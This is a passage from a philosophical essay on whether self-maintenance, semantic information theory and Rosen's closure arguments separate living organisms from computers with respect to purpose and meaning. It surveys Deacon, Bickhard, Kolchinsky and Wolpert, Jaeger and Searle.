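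A configuration can do things that its separate parts can't. For example, a wheel can roll, but a heap of spokes can't. Kim had already accepted this in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), where he pointed out that a ten-kilogram table has causal powers that none of its parts has. He denied only that a whole has powers beyond those of all its parts as arranged. Mossio and colleagues therefore disagree with him only if they mean to compare the whole with its parts as arranged. In that case they are rejecting the third claim, and would need evidence that molecules in organisms behave differently from how physics predicts.

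The contrast between organisms and machines doesn't depend on such evidence. Cells largely rebuild themselves, while computers don't, and this difference in how causes are arranged exists however anyone describes the two systems. Deacon and the closure theorists can therefore rely on weak emergence alone, but then they can't say that organisms have a kind of causal power no machine could have.

Both replies also apply to computer programs. When a computer switches from sorting a list by surname to sorting it by age, currents flow through different transistors because the program is different. Chips of different designs can run the same program, just as different molecules could make up an autogen, so Yablo's point about the pigeon applies here too. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) argues that the level of particles is not causally complete by itself in either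 digital computers, where algorithms determine outcomes, or biology, where constraints change over time. Kim could answer that a stored program is an arrangement of electric charges and is therefore already one of the physical causes. Whoever is right, a defender of computation can use the same arguments as Deacon, so Deacon can distinguish organisms from computers only by what their organisation does, in particular whether it maintains the system.

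### Guidance from external fields

In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that a system's purpose comes from a *field*, a larger physical structure that surrounds the system and guides it, and not from the system's internal organisation. Goal-directed behaviour is *persistent*, meaning that the system returns to its course after being knocked off it, and *plastic*, meaning that it can reach the goal from different starting points. They think both depend on the field. A sea turtle, for example, returns to the beach where it hatched by following the earth's magnetic field, which can guide it wherever it wanders. In their view, the turtle's brain plays an essential part, but only the field directs the turtle.

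They also describe an experiment on dung beetles, which roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles won't steal it. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the night sky, the beetles lost their way, while those that could see the Milky Way kept straight. Other fields include patterns of gene activity that guide cells in an embryo, and the swarms of mosquitoes that drive caribou across the Arctic. Even a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed on this theory, though only minimally.

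Machines easily count as goal-directed on this theory. *Field goals* (2022) compares a sunflower that follows the sun with a driverless car that follows satellite signals. McShea, in *Recent Research*, gives the example of a homing torpedo guided towards its target by the sound of a ship. He also extends the theory to human wants, but calls this extension speculative. If he is right, organisms and machines pursue goals in basically the same way.

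Deacon and García-Valdecasas would count the ball's rolling as a terminal process, not the pursuit of a goal. Their own answer is that the autogen's two processes guide each other. They consider this consistent with strict externalism because each process still depends on something outside itself.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because Babcock and McShea require only that a field lie outside the part it guides, not outside the organism. Hormones, for example, can guide a tissue in the same body. Babcock and McShea could perhaps treat the whole autogen as a field for the molecules in it.

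But their claim that only the field directs is too strong. Two turtles that hatched on different beaches may swim through the same magnetic field to different places, so something in the turtles must explain the difference. The Milky Way keeps the beetle's path straight but doesn't make the beetle flee from the pile. Babcock and McShea could answer that wants are fields too, since their list includes wants and intentions. But if those fields lie inside the animal, its goals come from within, much as Deacon says.

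### A test for purpose

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami think Deacon attributes too much to chemistry. They propose a *participation criterion*, which requires that end-directed behaviour be measurably different, in principle, from other behaviour, and that the difference not consist in bodily processes that physiology already explains. Otherwise, they argue, those processes would cause the behaviour on their own and the end would be superfluous.

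Froese and colleagues first apply the criterion to Rod Swenson's theory, which explains all order, including life, by the principle that a system takes whichever available path produces entropy fastest. They object that this equates having a purpose with a tendency found throughout nature. Purpose then has no role of its own, and nothing distinguishes a striving animal from heated oil. They add that an organism that used up its energy as fast as possible would soon die. Swenson accepts that living things can resist the fastest local path and use stored energy and information to reach distant resources. But the laws of thermodynamics have no foresight, so he still has to explain how the first organisms acquired these abilities.

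The autogen avoids this problem, though Froese and colleagues share the worry that it is inert until something breaks it. Their main complaint is that chemistry completely specifies what the autogen does, so it would behave the same way without a purpose.

This assumes that purpose is separate from the organisation. Deacon's autogen meets the first part of the criterion, because its organisation makes a measurable difference. In the earlier calculation, a working autogen saved most of its substrate, whereas the same catalysts without a shell used up nearly all of it. The autogen fails only the added requirement, and any theory that identifies purpose with a physical organisation would fail it too. By the same reasoning, heat would do nothing, because the motion of molecules already explains why a kettle boils. The criterion therefore gives Deacon little reason to change his view unless he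 already thinks that purpose is more than organisation.

Froese and colleagues think it does. According to their *irruption theory*, an agent's motives affect its body, but nobody can measure how, and the state of the body doesn't fully determine what the agent does. The effect of a motive therefore shows up as extra unpredictability, which they call an irruption. They suggest that living things can amplify small irruptions, and that their existing organisation then turns the resulting fluctuations into suitable behaviour.

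One way to measure this unpredictability is the *entropy rate* of a signal:

*h* = lim *H*(*X*ₙ | *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ₋₁) as *n* → ∞

Here *X*ₙ is the *n*th reading, and *h* is the uncertainty about the next reading that remains once all the earlier ones are known. A signal that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 has an entropy rate of zero, while fair coin tosses have a rate of one bit per toss. A signal with a higher rate is harder to compress, so a compression program can give a rough estimate of the rate. Froese and colleagues conjecture that the rate rises when meaning has more influence on behaviour.

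Researchers might record someone's brain activity while they reach for a cup, and again while a machine moves the same arm along the same path. If the entropy rate were no higher during the voluntary reach, that would count against the theory. A higher rate would be weak evidence for it, because reaching involves planning and muscle control, which could make the signal more varied even if the theory were false. Froese and colleagues recognise that the many processes in a living body are hard to separate.

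An earlier draft, *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, predicted faster entropy production instead. This is a different quantity, and experimenters would look for it in the heat the body gives off. An electric heater produces entropy quickly even when its temperature is steady and predictable.

A convincing test would need a system simple enough for physicists to calculate how much random variation to expect. If the variation exceeded that amount only when the system was pursuing an end, that would count against Kim's third claim. Froese and colleagues, who call their proposals speculative, argue from quantum mechanics that nature leaves room for such effects. But quantum mechanics gives definite probabilities, so a purpose that made a difference would have to change those probabilities, and ordinary randomness doesn't show that anything does.

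Even a positive result would leave the direction of behaviour unexplained. Extra noise might free Sid from habit, but it wouldn't make him climb the hill instead of sitting down. According to irruption theory, his body's organisation has to turn the noise into climbing. Froese and colleagues thought this kind of cause would make his ends superfluous.

A computer whose every step is determined by the one before would automatically fail the criterion. Adding randomness wouldn't help. Picking tokens at random makes a language model's output less predictable, but the random-number generator accounts for all of the extra uncertainty.

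## Does self-maintenance settle what a state is about?

Even if organisms have purposes of their own and computers don't, it takes a further argument to show that only organisms can have beliefs. The usual argument starts from error:

1. A state has content of its own only if some standard makes it right or wrong, whatever interpreters think.
2. There is such a standard only if something is at stake for the system.
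3. Something is at stake only for systems that work to keep themselves in existence.
4. So only self-maintaining systems have states with content of their own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Standards and stakes

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that a state has content only if there is a standard by which it can be wrong. Without one, it might carry information, as a tree ring does, but it wouldn't represent anything. But practical failure is not the same as falsehood, as Burge objected to theories that base content on function. The argument from self-maintenance needs a standard of truth, while a system's need to survive most naturally provides a standard of practical success.

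The claim that standards require stakes is more controversial. Fodor looked for the standard in the pattern of causal links, and teleosemanticists look for it in past selection. In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard argues against the appeal to selection by imagining a lion that, like Swampman, comes into existence by chance. Its heart works just like a zoo lion's, so if only the zoo lion's heart has a function, such functions make no difference to what an organism does. Like Deacon, he also denies that selection is the source of norms, because an organ must already be useful before selection can favour it.

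A teleosemanticist can reply that history often matters even when it makes no present physical difference. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, behaves like a real one but is still a forgery. Bickhard's remark about usefulness is harder to answer, but it shows only that some outcomes are useful before selection begins, not that usefulness can make a state true.

Bickhard also has to answer David Hume's objection that no statement about what ought to happen follows from statements of fact. On the usual reading, if "ought" appears only in the conclusion, it must have a factual definition, and replacing it with that definition would leave only facts. Bickhard answers that some definitions don't allow this replacement. David Hilbert's axioms for geometry, for example, define "point" and "line" by how they relate to each other, without giving a phrase to substitute for either. This answer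 removes one argument against getting norms from physics, but it doesn't show how to get them.

The remaining premise ties stakes to self-maintenance. Bickhard contrasts an atom, which stays stable until something hits it hard enough, with a candle flame, which goes out if it is sealed off. The flame helps keep itself going by melting wax and drawing in fresh air, but it can't switch to another activity when the wax runs out. A bacterium heading away from sugar can stop swimming and tumble instead. Bickhard calls this ability to switch activities *recursive self-maintenance*, which is close to what Di Paolo calls being adaptive.

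Survival may not be the only thing that can be at stake. Parents sometimes care more about their children's lives than their own. A defender of the argument can reply that these concerns grew out of simpler ones about staying alive. But even if they did, the concern that now makes a thought important need not be about the thinker's own survival.

### Measuring the information that matters

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) is the most exact attempt to connect meaning with survival. It defines *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition that depends on what a system does now, whether or not it has evolved.

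Their method starts with the mutual information *I*(*X*₀; *Y*₀), which measures how far the initial state of a system, *X*, reduces uncertainty about the initial state of its environment, *Y*. They then measure the system's *viability* at some later time τ as its negative entropy:

*V* = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the system is in state *x* at time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose this measure because a bacterium's atoms can be arranged in far more ways than the ones that make up a living bacterium. On one estimate, the ratio for *E. coli* is around 2 to the power of 46 million. A bacterium that might be in any of a huge number of states is therefore almost certainly dead.

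The next step is to scramble part of the match between the system and its environment, leaving everything else alone, and calculate how viable the system would then be at time τ. Semantic information is the least mutual information that preserves the original viability. Swapping rocks between fields has almost no effect on how many crumble within a year, so a rock has hardly any semantic information. The same is largely true of a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean. But birds that have hidden food for the winter are more likely to starve if they are moved to a different forest, because their memories no longer match the hiding places.

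### A forager with two bits

Suppose an animal's food is under either the left or the right tree, and the blossom is either red or white. All four combinations are equally likely. The animal's memory correctly records both location and colour, so it has two bits of information. The animal has time to visit only one tree. If it finds the food, it will be alive that evening, which we treat as a single state. If it doesn't, it will be in one of eight equally likely dead states.

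With its memory intact, the animal always survives. There is no uncertainty about its final state, so its entropy is 0. Scrambling its memory of the colour changes nothing. Scrambling its memory of the location means that it picks the right tree only half the time. Its chance of being alive is then 1/2, and its chance of being in any particular dead state is 1/16:

*S* = ½ log₂ 2 + 8 × (1/16) log₂ 16 = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 bits

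Viability therefore falls from 0 to −2.5. The animal needs the bit about location but not the bit about colour, so one of its two bits is semantic.

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example, food is in one of five places along a line. The agent starts in the middle with about 2.32 bits of information, which specify exactly where the food is. It can eat anything within one step, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places, and only about 1.37 bits are semantic.

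Entropy isn't a perfect measure of being alive. If every animal that missed the food ended up frozen in the same position, certain death would have an entropy of 0 and so count as perfectly viable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognise that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival. One alternative is to use the probability that the system is in a living state, but then someone has to specify which states count as living.

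Kolchinsky and Wolpert also stress that the scientist chooses how to measure viability, whereas Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, describe it as a property of the agent's own dynamics. If a scientist decides what counts as survival, the resulting meaning may belong partly to the scientist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert respond to this concern that an agent has to exist to pursue almost any goal, and that a system's dynamics might one day determine the right measure. Their response is reasonable for an animal, whose death makes an enormous difference however one describes it, but less convincing for a rock, whose crumbling isn't obviously a failure.

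### Simulated foragers and later results

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to a simulated forager. The forager crosses a flat surface at constant speed and steadily burns fuel. It detects food within a distance *R*, turns towards it, and collects it once it is within a shorter distance *r*. If the forager runs out of fuel, it dies. The paper uses the forager's expected lifetime as the measure of its viability.

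The researchers scrambled the information by adding noise η to the direction of the turn. With η at 0 the forager heads straight for the food, and with η at 1 it heads in a random direction. Each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits about where the food is. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

A little noise made almost no difference to how long the forager lived. Beyond a critical level, its life became much shorter. The geometry explains where this happens:

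η* = (1/π) arcsin(*r*/*R*)

For example, if the forager can detect food from twice as far away as it can collect it, its heading can be off by up to 30 degrees without making it miss. The critical noise level is then 1/6, and the forager needs log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits from each detection. More precise information would hardly help. Changing the forager's speed or search method did not change the threshold.

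Bartlett and colleagues report similar thresholds in networks of linked oscillators and in Daisy-World, a model in which living things help regulate a planet's climate. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) develops the planetary case, and *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) applies the theory to a computer model of bacteria following chemical signals. Most of these results come from models, though Bartlett and colleagues discuss possible experiments with synthetic cells and self-copying molecules.

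Other researchers tie semantic information less closely to survival. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) defines it as what a system needs to achieve its goal *or* maintain its existence. A drug-delivery system's goal comes from its designers, so this definition includes meaning that comes from designers, like the vending machine's. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, counts information as semantic if it has causal power over a system's future, and gives survival no special role. The mathematics of scrambling works with all these criteria, so it can't show that survival is the right one.

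### How much, but not what

Sowinski and colleagues say that the theory shows "exactly how much information matters" to the forager. A theory of content also has to explain what the information is about. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that the *semantic content* of a system's state is the probability of each state of the environment, given the system's state, after all the unnecessary information has been scrambled. When the animal's memory records food under the left tree, this content assigns a probability of 1 to the food being there and does not specify the colour of the blossom.

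But suppose the animal's memory is right only nine times out of ten. The content of its record "left" is then a 0.9 probability that the food is under the left tree and a 0.1 probability that it is under the right. On the tenth day, the animal records "left" but the food is under the right tree. The animal seems to have made a mistake, but the content already allowed for this case. As with Joan's fox, knowing how often a state occurs with various things doesn't tell us which of them it represents.

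Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that misrepresentation occurs when information makes a system less viable. They mention a mutant bacterium that detects the direction of food and swims away from it. With a similar defect, our forager would remember where the food is but always visit the other tree. It would always die, and its entropy would be 3 bits. If its memory were scrambled, it would sometimes find the food by luck, and its entropy would be 2.5 bits. The information therefore has a value of −0.5 bits.

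This measures harm well, but it is a strange account of error. The defective forager remembers correctly every day but misuses the memory. Under the theory, it also has the same semantic content as the healthy forager, because both need the bit about location to produce their results. And because the value is an average over all the days, it can't be used to identify a particular day on which a normally useful memory was false.

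### Bickhard's anticipations

Bickhard thinks that theories of content go wrong when they start from a correspondence between a state and a thing. Three dots in Morse code stand for "s", but only for people who already know about dots, letters and the code. He argues that the same is true of natural correspondences. A count of neutrinos in a mine may depend on fusion in the sun, but it represents fusion only for physicists who already know about both. A state also corresponds to too many things. The brain activity of someone looking at a table corresponds to the table, but also to the table as it was yesterday and, through a long chain of causes, to the Big Bang.

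Bickhard's alternative starts from what a system is ready to do. Suppose a crow sees a walnut and becomes ready to drop it on a road and eat what comes out. This state anticipates that dropping the nut will lead to food. If the shell is empty, the anticipation was false, and the crow can discover this for itself because what happens next is not what it was ready for. On his view, a state represents something for a system only if the system could in some way detect that the state is wrong.

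This solves two of the problems with the forager. The crow is mistaken on a particular occasion, and its mistake doesn't depend on harm. Even if the missing kernel would have been poisonous, the crow's anticipation was still false.

It is less clear what the anticipation represents about the walnut. Dropping an empty nut could also lead to food if an experimenter had hidden a grub on the road. Bickhard would say that the crow's action *presupposes* certain conditions, as the circulation of blood presupposes a working heart. But these conditions include gravity and a hard road as well as a kernel. He could add that the crow can also shake the nut, weigh it in its beak or peck a hole in it, and that the kernel explains the results of all these actions. That narrows the content down, much as Fodor's different causal routes did for HORSE.

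More importantly, a mismatch between what a system anticipates and what happens is enough to explain the difference between true and false, without appeal to self-maintenance. A warehouse robot might anticipate that a box will lift, find that it doesn't, and record the failure. Its anticipation seems to be false for the same reason as the crow's. Bickhard can say that the failure doesn't matter to the robot, and so isn't a failure *for* it, but concern about the result looks like an additional requirement.

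### The hard problem of content

Some philosophers sympathetic to life-based accounts deny that living creatures automatically have content. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin argue that simple organisms can be directed at things in their surroundings without representing them as being any particular way. They call this directedness *Ur-intentionality*. They use the name "Hard Problem of Content" for the difficulty of explaining how anything in nature comes to have conditions under which it is true.

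Hutto and Myin argue against any theory of content built from correlation, shared structure and biological function. Part of their argument, as Salis (2022) summarises it in *The given and the hard problem of content*, is that two things varying together doesn't give either of them content. They accept that functions provide a standard for when an animal's activity goes well or badly, but deny that it is a standard of truth. They also think that we can fully explain how a frog catches flies by describing how it responds to them, without adding that something in the frog is true.

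Beliefs can also differ in content in ways that biology seems unable to distinguish. The review of *Radicalizing Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses this problem for biological functions, but it also arises for stakes. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, meeting Jones is exactly as dangerous as meeting the Mad Strangler, so a person's interests can't explain how a belief about Jones differs from a belief about the Mad Strangler.

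Mann and Pain, in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, defend teleosemantics against Hutto and Myin's objection, which they say combines two demands, that content can be true or false and that it is finely divided in this way. Separating the demands is helpful, because a frog's signal might be false even if nothing settles whether it means "fly" or "food". Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, argues that earlier naturalistic theories had already solved the problem, and that Hutto and Myin ask more of simple minds than of language.

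Hutto and Myin propose that content arises when creatures learn to take part in social practices, especially linguistic ones, in which they hold themselves and one another to standards. Critics answer that if the hard problem defeats other naturalistic theories, it should defeat this one too. Hutto and Myin reply that they can draw on anthropology and developmental psychology as well as biology. Those extra resources help, but they still have to explain how a group of creatures without true or false thoughts could come to treat a noise as false. If their solution works, staying alive is at most part of the explanation of content, because bacteria stay alive without such practices.

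### Does Deacon presuppose aboutness?

In his London Review of Books review, Fodor suspected Deacon of circular reasoning. Consciousness is always consciousness *of* something, and a mechanism with a function is supposed to do something. Fodor thought both therefore involve intentionality, so neither can explain it. He also objected to Deacon's suggestion that we experience the effort of changing a resistant process as the intensity of an emotion, because experiencing one thing *as* another already means having a state with content.

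The charge is fair about experience but less convincing about functions. A heart can have the function of pumping blood without containing anything that is about pumping, and the equations for the autogen's repair contain no term for representation. Deacon can therefore describe a simple kind of purpose without assuming what he wants to explain.

The circle is harder to avoid at the next step. García-Valdecasas and Deacon accept that people normally think of purposeful action as guided by a representation of its end, and that a natural theory of such purposes would need a natural theory of representation. They avoid the circle by claiming only the thin sense of "representation" that biologists apply to DNA, but a representation in this sense needn't be true or false. If the autogen represents its surroundings only in this sense, Deacon still has to explain truth, and if it represents them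 in the full sense, he has assumed something he didn't establish from the chemistry.

### Some hard cases

A person may wonder whether 91 is prime. Usually nothing in the person's life depends on the answer, so scrambling the thought wouldn't affect their viability. The thought would then contain no semantic information by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. Bickhard's account handles this case better, because someone who thinks that 91 is prime anticipates that 91 pebbles won't form several equal rows of more than one, and can discover the mistake by making seven rows of thirteen. Bickhard's followers also allow a thinker to reflect on and test earlier thoughts, which would cover mental arithmetic. The account seems harder to apply to the thought that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. No finite search could show that thought to be false. A proof might, but someone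 can understand the thought without any idea of how to prove or disprove it.

An astronomer's belief that a distant galaxy contains a large black hole raises a similar problem. The astronomer will never interact with the galaxy, and the light now reaching the telescope left it millions of years ago. The belief may lead the astronomer to expect certain instrument readings, but it is about the galaxy, not the readings. A causal theorist can explain this more easily, since the galaxy helped to cause the belief.

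True beliefs can also harm the people who hold them. Suppose two climbers cross a narrow ledge. One sees how narrow it is, panics and falls. The other wrongly thinks it is wide and walks across safely. If this happened regularly, accurate information about ledges would have negative value, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account would count the climber who was right as misrepresenting the ledge. One could reply that accurate perception is usually helpful, so a state's content should depend on what helps in normal conditions. But normal conditions are usually those in which the state helped in the past, so this reply makes the theory much more like teleosemantics.

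The final case is a fully conscious patient who can't move. Machines breathe for her, feed her and clean her blood, and nurses deal with anything that goes wrong. She looks out of the window and thinks that it is raining. A defender of self-maintenance can point out that her cells still rebuild themselves, unlike Bickhard's vat, in which pumps maintain the whole chemical process from outside. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why her thought is about rain. Her cells would do the same work, and the staff would keep her alive, whether or not her thoughts matched the weather.

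One could treat the patient and the hospital as a single self-maintaining system, but the hospital doesn't need her to know about the weather either. Or one could say that her brain developed while she had to look after herself. In that case, her past explains the content of her present thought, as a teleosemanticist would say.

### Needed for content, or enough for it?

These cases are a serious problem for the claim that self-maintenance alone settles what a state is about. A candle flame helps to maintain itself but has no beliefs. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that a hurricane may also sustain itself without using any information about its surroundings. Even where an organism does use information, its need to survive doesn't distinguish Jones from the Mad Strangler or connect the patient's thought with rain. Something else has to do that, such as causal links, a history of learning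 or a shared language.

The patient and the mathematician are both alive, so neither is a counterexample to the claim that self-maintenance is *needed* for content. A country needs a legal system before anyone can own a house there, but having a legal system doesn't determine who owns which house. Similarly, having something at stake might make a system capable of thought, while its causal links determine what it thinks about.

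A counterexample would have to be a thinker with nothing to maintain, such as a being that nothing can destroy and that needs no food, energy or repair. If this being counts some pebbles, concludes that there are 90, then counts again and finds 91, it seems to have been wrong, although the mistake couldn't have threatened its existence. The example doesn't prove that such a being is possible, and someone who thinks that content requires stakes may say that the being must at least care about getting the number right. But caring about a number is not the same as working to stay in existence. To rule the being out, a defender of self-maintenance has to show that nothing could care about anything unless its own existence depended on what it did.

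## Can a computer have the organisation of a living thing, or only simulate it?

Suppose that nothing can have beliefs unless it maintains itself as living things do. That would rule out computers only if they can't maintain themselves in this way. People give two reasons for thinking they can't. One is that no program could capture the organisation of a living thing. The other is that even a program that captured it perfectly would only describe life, as a forecast describes rain. People often treat these as a single reason, although either could be right if the other were wrong.

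### Rosen's circle

Rosen, who held that an organism makes all its own efficient causes, claimed in *Life Itself* (1991) that no Turing machine could simulate a system organised like this. He described the organisation with three equations:

*B* = *f*(*A*)

*f* = Φ(*B*)

Φ = *B*(*f*)

Here *f* is a cell's metabolism, which turns raw materials *A* into a network of biochemical reactions, *B*. A repair process, Φ, uses *B* to make *f*. Something also has to make Φ, and Rosen avoided an endless series of makers by having *B*, which the cell already has, make it. Each of *f*, *B* and Φ is therefore both a maker and a product.

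Rosen argued that a computer can't do this. He thought that two occurrences of the same element in a computer are different states, which have to be physically separate. But if *f* as a maker is separate from *f* as a product, something else has to make the maker, and the endless series returns.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, replied by solving Rosen's equations. They used the λ-calculus, a formal language from the 1930s that can express everything a Turing machine can compute. In this language the same expression can be a function in one place and the thing a function acts on in another. Writing (*f A*) for *f* applied to *A*, and combining the three equations, gives

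*f* = ((*f A*) *f*)(*f A*)

This equation defines *f* in terms of itself, but it can still have a solution, just as *x* = *x*/2 + 3 has the solution *x* = 6. Let *G* be the operation that turns any *x* into ((*x A*) *x*)(*x A*). We then need an *f* that *G* leaves unchanged. The λ-calculus contains an expression *Y* such that *YG* = *G*(*YG*) for any *G*. So *f* = *YG* is a solution, and *B* and Φ follow from it.

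A computer running this solution never produces anything, because to find out what *f* does to *A* it first has to work out *f*, which requires working out *f* again, and so on for ever. Mossio and colleagues offer it only as proof that a solution exists, and hope that some of the unlimited number of other solutions will make biological sense. They suggest writing three programs, for metabolism, repair and replication, each of which writes the next. Programmers already write rings of this kind for amusement, in which each program prints the code of the next and the last prints the code of the first.

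Rosen had also required a simulation to halt with an answer. Mossio and colleagues point out that a process can be computable without halting. A program that controls traffic lights, for instance, isn't supposed to halt. Turing's proof concerns a different question. It shows that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt on that input.

### What survives of Rosen's claim

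Some of Rosen's defenders answered that his circle is *impredicative*, meaning that it defines something by reference to a collection that includes that thing, as "the tallest person in the room" does. They thought nothing impredicative could be computable. Mossio and colleagues deny that the equations are impredicative, because the equations define three items through one another and not through a collection. They add that computer scientists already use an impredicative system, System F, to design programming languages. Two of the defenders, Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, later accepted that impredicative definitions can be computable.

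Another defence is that the critics have misread Rosen. *Closing the Loop* (2024) points out that he never used the word "computable" in *Life Itself*, and takes his point to be that step-by-step models of computation can't capture self-reference. But Mossio and colleagues quote a passage in which Rosen says that if a function is simulable, some Turing machine will calculate it and halt. That is very close to the usual definition of "computable". And the λ-calculus handles this kind of self-reference easily, even though it computes no more than a Turing machine.

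Critics also doubt Rosen's starting point. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that the replication step doesn't follow from the rest of his scheme, and that he should have postulated it. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's proof treats living systems as unchanging over time and independent of what they are made of. Enactive theorists, who sometimes rely on the proof, reject both assumptions.

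Rosen does seem to be right that life isn't computable in one sense. He distinguished a simulation from a *model*, whose efficient causes have to match those of the system it models. A Turing machine has only one efficient cause, the head that reads and writes its symbols. Mossio and colleagues concede that no machine anyone has built produces its own head, and they say that life isn't computable in this sense. Like the two programs that restored each other from disk, the three programs in the ring can't make the processor that runs them. But this claim concerns what computers are made to do, not what they can calculate, and it belongs with the argument that a computation of life isn't alive.

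Mossio and colleagues also suspect that turbulence inside the cell might make a complete model of life uncomputable. A simulation that moves in discrete steps may behave differently from a continuous process that is sensitive to tiny differences. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, urge caution because the proofs that some physical questions are undecidable concern mathematical models that involve infinities. Nobody has shown that nature contains the same infinities. Even if it does, this kind of uncomputability would not explain why a bacterium has purposes and a storm doesn't, because storms are turbulent too.

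### Relevance in an ill-defined world

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give a newer argument that living things do something no algorithm can. They call a setting like chess, where the rules settle what counts as a move and what counts as winning, a small world, a term they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. A dog in a strange kitchen is in a large world. There is a humming fridge, a puddle, a smell of bacon and a closed door, and no rules settle which of these matter or what problem the dog should be solving. They call the ability to pick out what matters *relevance realisation*, and they think even bacteria have it.

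They think organisms manage this by constantly playing competing strategies off against each other, and switching when one stops working. Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem.
2. An algorithm can deal only with problems that its rules have already defined, explicitly or implicitly.
3. So an algorithm can't do what every organism has to do.

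The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise, which is plausible for a chess program but less so for a system that learns. Suppose a neural network learns from greenhouse photographs to predict which tomato plants will wilt. Each photograph has a million pixels in 256 shades, so the engineers fixed the set of possible photographs in advance. But nobody programmed the network to detect a faint curl at the edge of a leaf, and perhaps nobody knew that the curl mattered.

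Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, responds to cases like this by saying that the correlations a network finds were "fully precoded in the data", even if people couldn't see them. This can be read in two ways, and neither separates algorithms from animals. If it means that the photographs contained the information, it is true, but light reaching a frog's eye also contains information about flies, and the frog's eye has a fixed set of receptors. The other reading, that someone had already picked out the distinctions that matter, is false of the network.

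One remaining difference is that people decided wilting was worth predicting. Jaeger holds that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, whereas an organism makes itself and so has the goal of staying alive. This claim seems to be the real support for his conclusion, and it is much the same as Deacon's claim about stakes. It may be true, but it doesn't follow from the limits of computation.

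Jaeger and colleagues also say that relevance realisation isn't algorithmic because it is impredicative, and because an organism's goals, actions and opportunities continually shape one another. Neither property is enough to make a process uncomputable. System F is impredicative but computable, and a short program can calculate how foxes and rabbits change each other's numbers. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that organisms also create new kinds of opportunity, as beavers do when they turn a stream into a pond, whereas a program's list of possibilities is fixed. But a program can add new variables to its memory as it runs, so they would have to show that no fixed set of rules could generate the new possibilities. The laws of physics, which organisms obey, may themselves be a fixed set of rules.

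The argument also has a narrower target than its conclusion suggests. By an algorithm, Jaeger and colleagues mean a finite set of symbols that encode operations for a universal Turing machine. A computer made of reacting chemicals, or of continuously varying voltages, might not run an algorithm in this sense. Jaeger allows for such machines. He thinks that artificial agency would need radically new materials and architectures, and that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence it will come from a biological laboratory. (Whether AI systems have since done things he thought impossible is a separate question.)

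Avoiding algorithms wouldn't be enough, though. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands discuss the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that controls a steam engine. It runs no algorithm, and an algorithmic version would apparently work much worse. But hardly anyone would say the governor has goals of its own.

### Storms and sums

John Searle gave the classic statement of the other argument in 1980, when he remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us all drenched. More recently, *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) mentions a simulated kidney, which filters no blood. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, points out that a graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis without making any glucose.

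These examples support an objection to simulation, not to artificial parts, which is why Lerchner says that his argument doesn't depend on biology being special. A dialysis machine, for instance, is artificial but does filter blood.

The usual reply is that some simulations are examples of what they simulate. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 7 and 5 really adds them, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. Rain and glucose seem to differ from these cases because they are particular substances, whereas a sum or a chess game is a pattern of steps that many materials can carry out. The question is then whether meaning requires particular substances or only a pattern of steps.

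On a causal theory, meaning isn't quite like either. A bank might train its staff on a copy of the program that keeps its accounts. The copy does exactly the same calculations, but nobody owes anyone money when it shows a balance of £500. A balance is real only if the program has the right connections to customers and deposits. Fodor held that a thought about rain needs both the right computations and the right links to rain. A simulation might have both if engineers connected it to the world. For Deacon, meaning also needs physical work that keeps the system going, so in that respect it is more like photosynthesis. Searle's storm therefore illustrates the disagreement but gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

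Kanai and Ma (2026) make a similar point about consciousness in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They argue that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious, and that anyone who denies that it is has to say which relevant feature of the brain's organisation is missing. They don't claim that every simulation of a brain would be conscious, or that any present computer is.

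### Does what a machine computes depend on an observer?

Some critics think that computation couldn't be the basis of anything, because a machine computes only if someone interprets it as computing. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states. Suppose an automaton goes from state 1 to state 2 and back to 1. A stone on a beach warms up over three minutes, so its condition is different in each minute. If we label its condition in the first and third minutes "1" and in the second "2", the stone has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules matched the program.

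If computing were no more than this, a stone would have every mind that running a program could produce. Requiring an interpreter for the labels would avoid this absurd result, but then computation couldn't explain original intentionality, because the interpreter would already need to have it.

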